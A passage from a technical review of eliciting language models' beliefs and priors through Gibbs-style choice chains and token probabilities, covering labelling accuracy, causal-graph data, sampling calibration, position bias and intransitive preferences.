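The recovery is also weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the prompt named the distribution and the model could use its formula to calculate. The researchers also set the temperature to 1 for the reasoning, so the stake was no longer the only source of randomness.

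### Labelling 64 claims at once

Choi and colleagues then applied the basic chain to two sets of questions with known answers. In TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the model labelled proposed answers true or false. In GSM8K verification, it judged proposed solutions to school maths problems. Each test had 256 questions with four claims each.

Each variable was the label of one claim. With 64 claims, the model saw 63 with their current labels, followed by the one it had to label. It then saw the new label when labeling the other claims. The researchers took 25 samples from each chain and gave each claim its majority label.

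They compared the chain with labelling each claim alone, and with labelling all 64 in one pass, repeated 25 times with a majority vote. They also ran *internal coherence maximisation*, which searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method to get accurate labels from a model without human supervision. The table shows the share of correct labels for two models without instruction tuning.

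| Method | TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA, OLMo 3 32B | GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim alone | 0.588 | 0.610 | 0.533 | 0.604 |
| One pass, fixed order | 0.714 | 0.696 | 0.757 | 0.783 |
| One pass, random order | 0.720 | 0.706 | 0.792 | 0.803 |
| Coherence maximisation | 0.701 | 0.709 | 0.699 | 0.787 |
| Gibbs chain | 0.744 | 0.776 | 0.888 | 0.869 |

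The chain did best in every column, and extra computing time doesn't explain its lead over a single pass. For Llama on GSM8K, 100 random-order passes took 27 minutes and reached 0.799, while a shortened chain took 18 minutes and reached 0.880. The lead was much smaller with fewer claims. With only four labels at a time, the chain scored 0.710 on the same task and random-order passes scored 0.693.

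Part of the chain's advantage may come from showing the model more examples. In a single pass, the model labels the first claim with no examples and the last with 63, so it sees about 32 on average. In the chain, it always sees 63. The chain can also correct an early mistake, which in a single pass would stay in the prompt for all later claims.

The comparison uses a modified version of coherence maximisation. Wen and colleagues had reported that the original version matched training on correct labels for both tasks. It included a check for logical contradictions, but Choi and colleagues found that the code derived these contradictions from the correct labels. For a question with three true claims and one false one, the check allowed only the correct set of labels and its exact reverse. Choi and colleagues removed the check and corrected a formatting error in the prompt. They also tried four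 settings for the method and reported the best, which favours coherence maximisation in the comparison.

Choi and colleagues also object to the method's goal. The method maximises the product of each label's probability given all the others, and this product can be higher for a less likely set of labels. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.4 to two claims both being true, 0.3 to only the first being true, and 0.3 to only the second being true. If both are labelled true, each label has a probability of 0.4/0.7 given the other, and the product is 0.33. If only the first is labelled true, the product is (0.3/0.7) × 1, or 0.43. The method would therefore reject the most likely answer. A Gibbs chain would visit all three combinations in proportion to their probabilities.

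Instruction-tuned models gained less from the chain. With 64 claims, the chain beat random-order passes by one or two percentage points in three of the four comparisons, and the two tied at 0.922 for OLMo on GSM8K. The researchers suggest that this model was already too strong to gain much from making its answers consistent. They chose every chain's length by rule of thumb and didn't calculate R̂, so they can't say whether the chains had converged.

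### Accurate labels and the model's beliefs

Choi and colleagues present the chain as a way to elicit a model's beliefs, and say that their results support the hypothesis about where a model's knowledge lies. The accuracy figures show that the model's answers about single claims contain correct information that a single pass misses. They are weaker evidence about beliefs, because they compare the labels with the truth instead of with what the model believes. For example, if a model believes the TruthfulQA claim that juice cleanses remove toxins from the body, a faithful method should label that claim true, which would lower its accuracy.

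Majority voting also discards the probabilities. A claim that the chain labels true in 13 of 25 samples counts the same as one it labels true in all 25. A chain that repeated the same label for a claim far too often could therefore score as well as one that sampled the model's beliefs in the right proportions.

One explanation for the accuracy is that correct labels are easier to predict from one another than incorrect ones. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops this into a theory for methods that maximise coherence, in which the pretrained model acts as a prior that favours labels with high joint probability. The prior is useful because the model was trained on a very large sample of text. On this account, coherence improves accuracy to the extent that training has made the truth predictable.

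But labels can also be consistent with one another because they follow a rule other than the intended one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several related methods on Llama 3.1 8B. In one of them, the model repeatedly relabelled examples with its previous labels in the prompt, much as the Gibbs chain does. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, the model labelled them by political leaning instead under most of the methods. The researchers argue that standard test sets overstate how well these methods work because they contain no feature more noticeable to the model than truth.

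Wen and colleagues found a related limit when they asked a model which of two poems was better. They had secretly defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, and coherence maximisation did no better than guessing. Neither study tested Large Language Gibbs, but it relies on the same kind of prompt. It may have scored highly partly because truth was the easiest pattern for the model to follow in its tests.

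### Causal graphs

In their last application, Choi and colleagues used the chain's samples as synthetic data to help infer a causal graph, in which arrows show which variables directly affect which others. A hundred real records often leave many graphs plausible, so they had Llama-3.1-8B generate 200 synthetic records from descriptions of the variables, such as a tuberculosis patient's age group and treatment outcome. An established learning algorithm then used the real and synthetic records together, counting each synthetic record half as much as a real one.

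They tested this on four published networks with known correct graphs, drawing the "real" records from those networks. The table shows the average number of arrows to add, remove or reverse to turn the learned graph into the correct one.

| Network | Variables | No synthetic records | One pass, random order | Gibbs chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| "Knowledge" | 6 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
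| "Disputed1" | 11 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 14.0 |
| Consequences of Covid | 15 | 33.5 | 31.7 | 32.0 |

The chain's records reduced the errors in all four networks, but single-pass records gave most of the same improvement and did slightly better for Covid. These results suggest that Llama represents useful information about how the variables are related, but they offer much less support for the chain as the best way to extract it.

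The method also can't use all the causal information the model might represent, because the scoring rule treats two graphs as equally good if they imply the same statistical independencies. If a model represents smoking as a cause of cancer and not the reverse, the learner may find an association between the two in the model's synthetic records, but it can't infer the arrow's direction directly from them.

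For the tuberculosis and "knowledge" networks, giving the synthetic records full weight made the ranking of possible arrows worse than using none. The synthetic records also made the ranking worse at half weight in a fifth dataset, about algae in water. Its variables had unexplained names such as "Te" and "Tu", and most of the values were "low" or "high". A chain on these variables has a unique stationary distribution like any other, even though the model had almost no information on which to base its answers.

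## Are a language model's answers stable and calibrated enough?

A chain can settle into a distribution even if the responder's answers are meaningless, so how useful the result is depends on whether the model's choices are calibrated and its answers are stable. Researchers have tested both properties on many models newer than the GPT-4 used in the colour experiment, mostly in studies unrelated to Markov chains.

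### Random draws on request

A direct test of calibration is to state a distribution in the prompt and repeatedly ask for one draw from it. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, ran this test on models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and Google's Gemini family. They made 1,024 separate calls for each of three targets: a uniform digit from 0 to 9, a uniform number between 0 and 1, and a standard Gaussian. They then used goodness-of-fit tests to calculate the probability that a correct sampler would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. The largest probability was about 2 in 10⁴², for Gemini 3.0 Pro on the Gaussian.

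With 1,024 draws, such tests detect even small errors, but these errors were large. In a related test, the prompt described a security agent that had to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one server 70% of the time and another 0.1%.

Changing the temperature didn't fix the draws. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 2, and the best result for the Gaussian still had a probability below one in ten million. At temperatures up to 10, the draws still failed, and the models often didn't follow the answer format.

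Much of the problem seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66% and another 31%. The base model, before post-training, gave every digit between 5% and 14%. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) followed an open model, OLMo 2, through three stages of post-training in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They measured total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The average distance from the target was 0.24 in the base model and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after the three successive stages.

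Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered only B, so it was using the instruction but giving the likelier option every time. In a chain, that would amount to a very high choice sharpness. On some targets, the log-odds between the two leading answers exceeded 14. Reducing them to 0.85, the log-odds for a 7-to-3 split, would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

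Yet when Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for all the probabilities in one reply, it described the same kinds of distribution almost perfectly, with an average distance of 0.03.

### From stated distributions to strawberries

The prompts in a strawberry chain never state a distribution, so these failures don't necessarily apply to it. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of miscalibration. A model may fail to match a distribution given in its prompt, or it may give too narrow a range of answers to a question that has many good ones. Only the second kind could directly affect a strawberry chain.

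There is a reasonable case for treating a model's ability to follow a stated probability as separate from its ability to predict words in ordinary text. To draw A 70% of the time on request, a model has to convert a number in its prompt into a token probability, and ordinary text gives it little practice at that. But it can learn the probability of "red" after "the strawberry was" directly from how often people write the phrase.

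However, post-training may sharpen all kinds of answers. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer opinion surveys in the role of described people, with no distribution in the prompt. For 57% of the person-question pairs, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls. Answers outside random-number tasks can therefore be nearly deterministic, but they aren't necessarily too sharp, since a real person who holds an opinion would mostly repeat it too.

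An experimenter could also set γ to 1 by convention, as researchers do with people, and treat the distribution the choices imply as the model's own. This causes problems when comparing models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose, and found that more capable models had stronger preferences. If colour choices follow the same pattern, the colours a more capable model chooses for "strawberry" will vary less than a less capable model's, even if both associate the same colours with the word.

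Training can make a model's draws match a stated distribution more closely. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small Qwen model that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 68%. After training that rewarded outcomes it had produced too rarely, it gave heads 4%. But a chain run on the retrained model would describe that model rather than the original, and nobody has shown that such training calibrates colour choices.

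Another remedy is to supply the randomness from outside the model. When Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters converted it into digits or Gaussian draws that passed the tests. The betting version of the Gibbs chain also uses outside randomness, in the form of a random stake. However, Gu and colleagues' prompt also gave the target distribution. For strawberries, the model would have to work out its own probabilities before it could use the random number.

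### When temperature sets the choice sharpness

Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that drawing a one-token reply at temperature T is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise of scale T to every token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. The earlier account of people and sliders had the same form, with noise of scale 1/γ. So T corresponds to 1/γ, provided that the scores are the log probabilities the experimenter wants to recover.

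A language model's answers may not be stable and calibrated enough. Suppose the difference between two colours' scores is κ times the difference between their log probabilities under p. The chain then settles on a distribution proportional to p^γ, where γ = κ/T. Doubling T halves γ, but the experimenter doesn't know κ and so doesn't know γ, even when T is 1.

Buchanan and Foster estimated a similar κ for twelve models that chose between investments. Their κ measures how far one percentage point of risk-adjusted return moves the score, and it ranged from 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B. Two models that rank the investments identically could therefore choose them in very different proportions at the same temperature.

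The relation T = 1/γ also fails for replies of several tokens. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give an example with three possible two-letter replies, ab, ba and bb, whose weights are 40, 25 and 25. At T = 1, ab is the most common reply, with a share of 44%. Raising the weights to the power 2 increases its share to 56%. Setting T = 0.5 instead squares the weight of each token in turn. For the first token, a then has weight 40² and b has weight 50², because b begins two replies with weights of 25 each, and the share of ab falls from 44% to 39%. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that the two operations coincide only on the last token. In a chain where the model writes a hue such as 352, the relation therefore holds only if the model's vocabulary has the whole number as one token.

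Reasoning models raise a further difficulty because the probability of a reply is an average over all the reasoning the model might write first. Suppose 70% of the reasoning texts conclude in favour of A and the final letter repeats the conclusion. Lowering the temperature for only the final letter leaves the 70% unchanged, while lowering it throughout changes which reasoning the model writes, and no simple formula predicts the new percentage. Gu and colleagues measured replies instead of token probabilities because the reasoning may already have settled the answer. The reasoning doesn't always determine the reply, however. In one example, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning settled on 3, but the model replied 8.

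When Buchanan and Foster asked four open models to explain their reasoning before answering, κ rose in all four. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.04 to 0.18. Turning reasoning on may therefore narrow a recovered distribution even if the temperature stays the same.

### A bonus for the first option

Order bias can erase a distribution completely, as it did with the always-A responder. Partial bias is more common, and its effect is less obvious. Suppose a model follows the Barker rule for strawberries that are red, pink or green with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever colour comes first. This multiplies the first colour's odds by e², or about 7.4.

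The odds of choosing red over pink should be 2 to 1. With red first, they become 14.8 to 1, so the model chooses red 94% of the time. With pink first, they become 0.27 to 1, and it chooses red 21% of the time. If the computer randomises the order, the model chooses red 57% of the time, but the Barker rule requires 67%. By the same calculation, the model chooses red over green 71% of the time instead of 86%, and pink over green 62% of the time instead of 75%.

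Randomising stops the bias from favouring any particular colour, but it also moves every choice probability closer to 50%. The chain converges to probabilities of 0.47, 0.34 and 0.20.

It also loses detailed balance. Red now beats pink with odds of 1.35, and pink beats green with odds of 1.65. For the choices to follow the Barker rule for any distribution, red would have to beat green with odds of 1.35 × 1.65, or 2.23, but the actual odds are 2.48. A small current therefore runs from red to pink to green and back to red, making one extra circuit about every 380 steps. The stationary distribution still exists and the chains still agree, so R̂ does not detect the problem.

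| Responder and order | Red | Pink | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order bias | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Bonus of 2, order randomised | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Bonus of 2, candidate always first | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Bonus of 2, current colour always first | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Bonus of 2, order randomised, T = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

Lowering the temperature to get cleaner answers can have the opposite effect, as the last row shows. Without the bonus, T = 0.5 would sharpen the distribution to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. With it, the distribution becomes flatter, because a lower temperature amplifies the bonus along with the preference. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the first option, and each colour gets one third.

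To cancel the bonus in a chain, the experimenter can ask each question in both orders and move only if the candidate wins both times. The chance that the candidate wins both times, divided by the chance that the current colour does, is the product of the candidate's odds in the two orders. The bonus multiplies one of these odds and divides the other, which leaves (p(x')/p(x))². The chain then satisfies detailed balance for p², and for one-token answers with κ = 1, running it at T = 2 recovers p. This works even if the size of the bonus differs from pair to pair, but it requires twice as many questions and leads to many more rejections.

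Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models a choice between two identical investments, so that only the label and position could matter. In nine of the twelve, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the less favoured label got less than 5% of the choices on average. A bonus of 2 would have left it with 12%, so the bonuses in these models appear to be larger than that.

Choices between different investments were less one-sided. Among the seven open models, the average bonus ranged in size from 0.17 to 1.38, and Gemma 4 favoured the second option. When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, these models always chose it in both orders. They chose by position in 14% of pairs where the higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% of pairs where the two investments were about equally attractive. This is a problem for chains that make small proposals, because most of their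 questions are near ties.

In the four models that Buchanan and Foster tested with reasoning, the bonus grew to between 1.1 and 2.6, and in Qwen3 8B it switched to the second option. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) also reports a position preference that changed direction, in models that weren't using reasoning. In that study, three Qwen base models answered almost entirely by position when asked about pairs of sentences in which one was stereotyped, so they looked perfectly neutral when their answers were averaged over both orders.

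Other recent results on position bias are mixed. *PerSo* (2026) tested 15 models on choices between two persuaders, and 12 of them picked the first between 45% and 58% of the time. This is only limited evidence against position bias, because questions with a clear answer would produce an even split however the model handled ties. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first option by 16 percentage points when restating its view freely, but towards the last by 13 points in a forced choice and 23 points in a yes-or-no question. An experimenter therefore can't measure the bias in one format and subtract it in another. Wang and colleagues, who found large position biases in several of their 20 models, estimated the bias from the same choices they were analysing.

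### Choices that go in circles

If a model chooses red over pink, pink over green and green over red, no distribution over colours can explain its choices. Even if it makes each of these choices 90% of the time, the chain spends a third of its time at each colour by symmetry, just as it would with a responder that had no preferences.

How often this happens depends heavily on the task. In Buchanan and Foster's investment choices, 86% to 100% of the testable preference chains were consistent after correction for position. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) reports 99.78% transitivity for GPT-5.1 over 10,296 pairs of scenarios. Models did worse when judging long answers to questions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) varied the severity of moral dilemmas and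 the order of the options, and found that none of five models made transitive choices in all 12 sets. GPT-5.2 came closest, with a single ranking of moral principles explaining 10 sets.

Wang and colleagues found that cycles become rarer as models become more capable. But the Barker rule also requires the odds to multiply. If red beats pink 2 to 1 and pink beats green 3 to 1, red must beat green 6 to 1. A model that always picks the better option has no cycles, but its chain still stops at a peak. GPT-5.1 gave the same answer in all ten repetitions for 74% of the pairs.

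In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used a test that falls between these two standards. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Any model that compares fixed scores with independent, identically distributed noise satisfies this condition. They tested seven open models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, using four wordings and both orders. The models violated the condition significantly more than noise could explain, even within a single wording and order. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

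Chawla and colleagues suggest that one model may contain several consistent rankings and use a different one from call to call. Three rankings are enough to make its preferences circular. If a model is equally likely to rank the colours red, pink, green; or pink, green, red; or green, red, pink, then red beats pink in two of the three rankings, pink beats green in two, and green beats red in two. They found that a mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. The number of rankings is less certain, because they estimated nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B on moral dilemmas, and their method became less reliable at five in simulations.

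If one model's answers come from several different rankings, a chain run on that model resembles a chain that passes between people with different ideas, and the recovered distribution may not match any of the rankings. Starting fresh conversations doesn't help, because the model may switch rankings each time.

### Rewording, updates, refusals and memory

A chain with one fixed wording has fixed transition probabilities, so the convergence theorem still applies, but another wording might lead to a different distribution. Buchanan and Foster asked about the same investments in three ways. When they replaced full sentences with a compact table, their estimate of Llama 3.1 8B's risk aversion fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002. Estimates for Gemma 4 31B stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050, so some models are much less sensitive to wording than others.

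A model's preference between two options can also depend on what else is offered. Adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others should leave the odds between those two unchanged. No model fully passed this test, and Gemma 4's score corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds. This problem doesn't directly affect a chain of two-option questions, but the results may differ from those of a chain that offers more options at each step.

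Jang and colleagues varied the wording and the order of options between calls, which brought their simulated survey answers 21% closer to real ones. In a chain, the same variation would widen the recovered distribution, but part of the width would come from the experimenter's choice of wordings.

A company that runs a model on its own servers may replace it halfway through an experiment. All the chains would then start drifting towards the new distribution together. Because they would still agree with one another, comparing the chains wouldn't detect the change, but comparing the first half of each chain with the second might. Nobody appears to have measured this in a chain experiment. Researchers usually guard against it by requesting a dated version, as Cui and Yu did for all four of their closed models. Buchanan and Foster did the same for OpenAI's models, but for Google's they used an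 identifier ending in "latest", which may refer to different models at different times.

If the program keeps the current stimulus whenever the model refuses, refusals only slow the chain down, provided that the prompt doesn't reveal which stimulus is current. People who sometimes ignore the candidate have the same effect. However, the chain can never reach a stimulus that the model always refuses to consider.

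Random picks are worse. Chawla and colleagues note that models often refuse to choose in hard moral cases and may say that they are picking at random, so they allowed for this with a probability α:

probability of choosing i over j = α/2 + (1 − α) × (the usual probability).

With α = 0.3, the strawberry chain settles on 0.51, 0.33 and 0.16. Telling the model that it may decline would replace these random answers with refusals, which do less harm.

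Asking each question in a fresh conversation removes the model's memory of earlier trials, but what the prompt shows can still distort its answers. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for uniform digits while showing it its previous digit. The digits were strongly autocorrelated, with the correlation changing sign at every step, as the model jumped between digits around 1 and 2 and digits around 7. When they showed it all its earlier digits, the frequencies became roughly uniform, though the model still tended to avoid values close to the last one.

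Every chain has some autocorrelation, which alone doesn't make a recovered distribution wrong, but these draws should not have depended on the last value at all. In iterated learning, the last answer generates the data in the next prompt, so an experimenter can't easily tell whether the model is using the data sensibly or just tending to move away from any number in the prompt.

### Mixing models or prompts

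If an experimenter sends each question to a randomly chosen model or wording to average out these quirks, the chain still converges because the mixture has fixed transition probabilities. However, it doesn't converge to the average of the separate distributions. Confident responders have more influence on the result, as in Navarro and colleagues' election chains.

The same thing can happen with two models. Suppose the possible answers are X and Y. One model's own distribution gives each answer a probability of 50%, but the model repeats the answer in its prompt 95% of the time. The other model receives one question in ten and always answers X. From Y, the chain moves to X with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145. From X, it moves to Y with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. It spends 0.145/(0.145 + 0.045), or 76%, of its time at X. Averaging the two models' own distributions, weighted by the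 share of questions each receives, would give 55%.

Running a separate chain for each model and wording avoids this. The experimenter can then see how much the chains' results differ and average them with weights chosen in advance.

### Checks to run alongside a chain

Repeating a pair shows whether the choices vary at all. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used ten trials in each order, which is enough to estimate a rough preference but not to test calibration. If a calibrated model chooses green over red one time in seven, ten trials will contain no green choices 21% of the time. With 30 trials, that chance falls to 1%. The most useful pairs to repeat are those the chain visited, since they include the near ties.

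Asking in both orders separates preference from position. The experimenter should record the log-odds in each order, not just the overall average, because a model that answers only by position also averages one half. If both log-odds are for the same colour, their average is the preference and half their difference is the position bonus.

Loops of three options test whether the odds multiply as the Barker rule requires. They detect strong cycles quickly but order bias poorly. In the example with a bonus of 2, the odds for red against green are only 11% higher than the other two pairs imply, and detecting that difference from choices alone would take about 4,600 calls per pair. Loops also can't reveal γ, because odds that multiply correctly still do so after squaring.

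Running chains from several starting points, as Cui and Yu did with coins, detects responders whose chains always depend on where they started. But passing this test doesn't show that the responder is sampling.

Experimenters can test the width of the recovered distribution only if they planted the true one, as with the farm fish that people learned to recognise. They can then estimate γ by comparing the two widths. Showing the model examples is a better test than naming the distribution, because a model given the name can calculate the answer from a formula.

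To allow for sampling error, Arabi and colleagues subtract the distance expected from a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. For a chain, the number of draws should be the effective sample size. A good result on invented fish would not show that the model chooses as well among strawberries, so the planted category should be as close as possible to the real one in format, number of dimensions and difficulty.

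## What the recovered distribution says about the inside of a model

Even if a language model passes all of these checks, they don't settle what its recovered distribution describes. Zhu and colleagues call the distribution a representation, but they infer it entirely from GPT-4's answers and present their method as complementary to research on activations. "Representation" can mean that the distribution summarises how the model judges strawberries, or that the network stores something like the distribution and uses it when judging, which is much harder to show.

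### A representation as a role in judgments

Psychologists can rarely see inside the people they study, so they often identify a representation by its role in judgments. Suppose one distribution over strawberry colours predicted which of two colours GPT-4 chooses, which colour it writes when asked for one, and which of two photographs it picks as more typical. It would be reasonable to call that distribution GPT-4's representation of strawberry colour, even without knowing how the network produces the answers.

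Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, defend this kind of inference using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses, and the physical parts that implement them. They discuss priors from iterated learning as part of the problem the system solves. On this reading, a prior over lifespans describes the problem that GPT-4 behaves as if it were solving. They argue that a Bayesian description is useful even if a model follows Bayes' rule only roughly, because researchers can learn from the departures what else needs explaining.

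Indirect questions can reveal associations that a model doesn't state. In one example, GPT-4 was asked to pair words with the names Julia and Ben, and it often paired "home" and "wedding" with Julia and "management" and "salary" with Ben. When asked directly whether women are poor at management, it advised against stereotyping. This is a good reason to use indirect methods, but it also suggests that the model's direct and indirect answers don't come from the same distribution.

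The best test is therefore whether a recovered distribution predicts judgments in another format, and there is little evidence that it does. GPT-4's recovered prior about genes and proteins helped predict new judgments, but the questions were the same as in the chain. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives a reason for caution. The paper fitted a utility, a score for how much a model prefers an outcome, to forced choices from seven models. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' other behaviour.

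### Different mechanisms, the same answers

Convergence is no evidence of a stored distribution. A well-behaved chain settles whatever produces the answers, even with the model that always replies "A".

Even well-calibrated choices can come from very different mechanisms. Three programs could each choose red over pink two times in three:

- One looks up the probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 in a table.
- Another has a list of 100 strawberries, of which 60 are red and 30 pink. It picks from the list at random until it gets one of the two colours on offer.
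- A third calculates how far each colour is from pure red, adds noise of the right size, and chooses the closer one.

Only one of these programs stores the probabilities, but a chain can't tell them apart.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies this problem in two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. It shows that two such networks can compute the same function with different internal representations, or different functions with similar ones. For example, a network might represent each colour by two internal numbers, with red at (0, 0), pink at (1, 0) and brown at (0, 1.5), and output their sum. A second network could double the first number and halve its weight in the sum. Every output would be the same, but the colour closest to red inside the network would change from pink to brown.

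Braun and colleagues also found that networks whose answers are robust to random changes in their weights have much less of this freedom. If language models are similarly robust, their answers may reveal more about their internals than the example suggests. But we can't tell how much more from a result about two-layer networks, supported by simulations of nonlinear ones.

A model's choice can also depend on several quantities at once. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that different beliefs can explain the same choice if the weights given to mistakes also differ. A model that orders a medical test might assign the disease a 50% probability and treat a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. It might instead assign a 10% probability and treat a missed case as nine times as bad. In both cases, the model would be indifferent between ordering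 the test and not ordering it, so the choice alone can't identify the belief.

A recovered distribution may still summarise a model's judgments. That might be enough for someone who only wants to predict which strawberry the model will choose, but anyone who wants to change its choices by editing the network needs to know which program the model resembles.

### One question instead of hundreds of draws

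What a researcher can learn depends partly on their access to the model. Answers alone are enough to run a chain, which can search a space too large to list. The stick-figure animals, for example, each occupied less than 0.01% of their search space. But estimating a single two-in-three preference from answers to within five percentage points takes about 340 independent draws. If the reply is one letter and the model's interface reports token probabilities, one question is enough to measure that preference.

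Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, extend this to longer replies. They find the token that settles the choice, take the probabilities of the options at that point, and rescale them to sum to 1. They call the result *model belief* and the option the model picks *model choice*. They use "belief" as a convenient label and take no position on whether language models have beliefs.

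The words before the deciding token can differ from run to run, so the probabilities at that token can differ too. Sun and Zhang prove that the two measures still have the same average when the program samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In any one run, the model belief for an option is the chance of choosing it given the words before the deciding token. Averaging that chance over everything the model might have written before that token gives the overall chance of choosing the option. Model belief varies less between runs because it leaves out the randomness of drawing the deciding token.

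They tested how many fewer runs model belief needs by asking GPT-4o to choose between two brands of nappies, or neither. Huggies cost 30 cents each, and Pampers ranged from 25 to 40 cents. They ran each of the 16 prices 1,000 times, then checked how many runs they needed to estimate the effect of price. Estimating it to within 10%, with 95% confidence, took 5 runs per price using model belief and 93 using choices. Estimating it to within 5% took 16 and 383. Model belief needed about a twentieth as many runs as choices with GPT-4o, and about a sixth as many with GPT-5.2.

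The saving can disappear in models that reason before answering. If the reasoning has settled the answer, the probability of A at the final token is close to 1 or 0, so recording it is hardly better than recording the choice.

Token probabilities can also replace a chain when there are few options. If a model gives red odds of 2 to 1 over pink, and pink odds of 3 to 1 over green, a researcher can recover the distribution from those two questions: 0.6 for red, 0.3 for pink and 0.1 for green. With 3.7 million colours, the researcher still needs a chain or another search method to decide which colours to ask about.

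Token probabilities are especially useful for a very decisive model. At a choice sharpness of 10, a short chain would return almost nothing but red, though the token probabilities still contain the shape of the distribution. Dividing the log-odds by 10 restores the original odds, but the researcher would need outside information to know that the sharpness is 10. Token probabilities measure very precisely how likely a model is to give each answer, but they don't show that these likelihoods are calibrated.

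### Inferring a prior without a chain

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) estimates a prior directly from token probabilities. It treats this as an *inverse problem*, which means working backwards from observations to the unknown quantity that produced them.

Every prompt has the same set of possible answers. For each answer, Cheng and colleagues take the logarithm of its probability divided by that of a reference answer. If yᵢ is the list of these log-ratios for prompt i, their model is

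yᵢ = u + δᵢ + noise.

Here u is the prior in log-ratios, shared by all the prompts, and δᵢ is the evidence in prompt i. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms. If the prior odds of red over pink are 3 to 1 and the evidence in the prompt favours pink by 2 to 1, the resulting odds are 1.5 to 1 in favour of red.

Cheng and colleagues assume Gaussian noise with variance σ², and they start from a Gaussian distribution for u, centred on zero with variance 1/τ. They search for the most probable u with an optimisation program, but under these assumptions it also has a simple formula. For m prompts,

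u = Σ(yᵢ − δᵢ) / (m + τσ²).

With many prompts, this is almost the average of the log-ratios after subtracting the evidence. If the evidence favours no answer, the recovered prior is the model's average log-ratios converted back to probabilities.

That average can differ from how often the model gives each answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.99 on one prompt and 0.5 on another. It would choose that answer about 75% of the time across the two prompts, but averaging the log-odds gives a prior of 91%. Averaging log-odds has the advantage of cancelling a fixed bonus for the first option if each answer appears equally often in each position. In a chain, the same bonus flattens the recovered distribution even when the order is random.

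Cheng and colleagues first checked the method on artificial data with a known prior and varying evidence. The method recovered the prior well, whereas a plain average of the outputs drifted towards the answers the evidence favoured. They generated the data from their own formula, so this check tests the calculation but not whether language models follow the formula.

Their next test used a cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet. They gave models 200 strings of random letters, described each as encrypted text, and asked for the shift, from 0 to 25. Random strings contain no message, so any consistent preference for one shift should come from the model. A particular string may happen to resemble English when decoded with some shift, which would favour that answer, but this should cancel out over many strings.

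All three models clearly preferred some shifts to others. The 1-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 favoured a few small shifts, and the larger version strongly favoured one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts.

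These could be expectations about ciphers or preferences for certain numbers. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Asking the models for numbers from 0 to 25 in unrelated tasks would help separate the two explanations.

### Stereotypes in three small models

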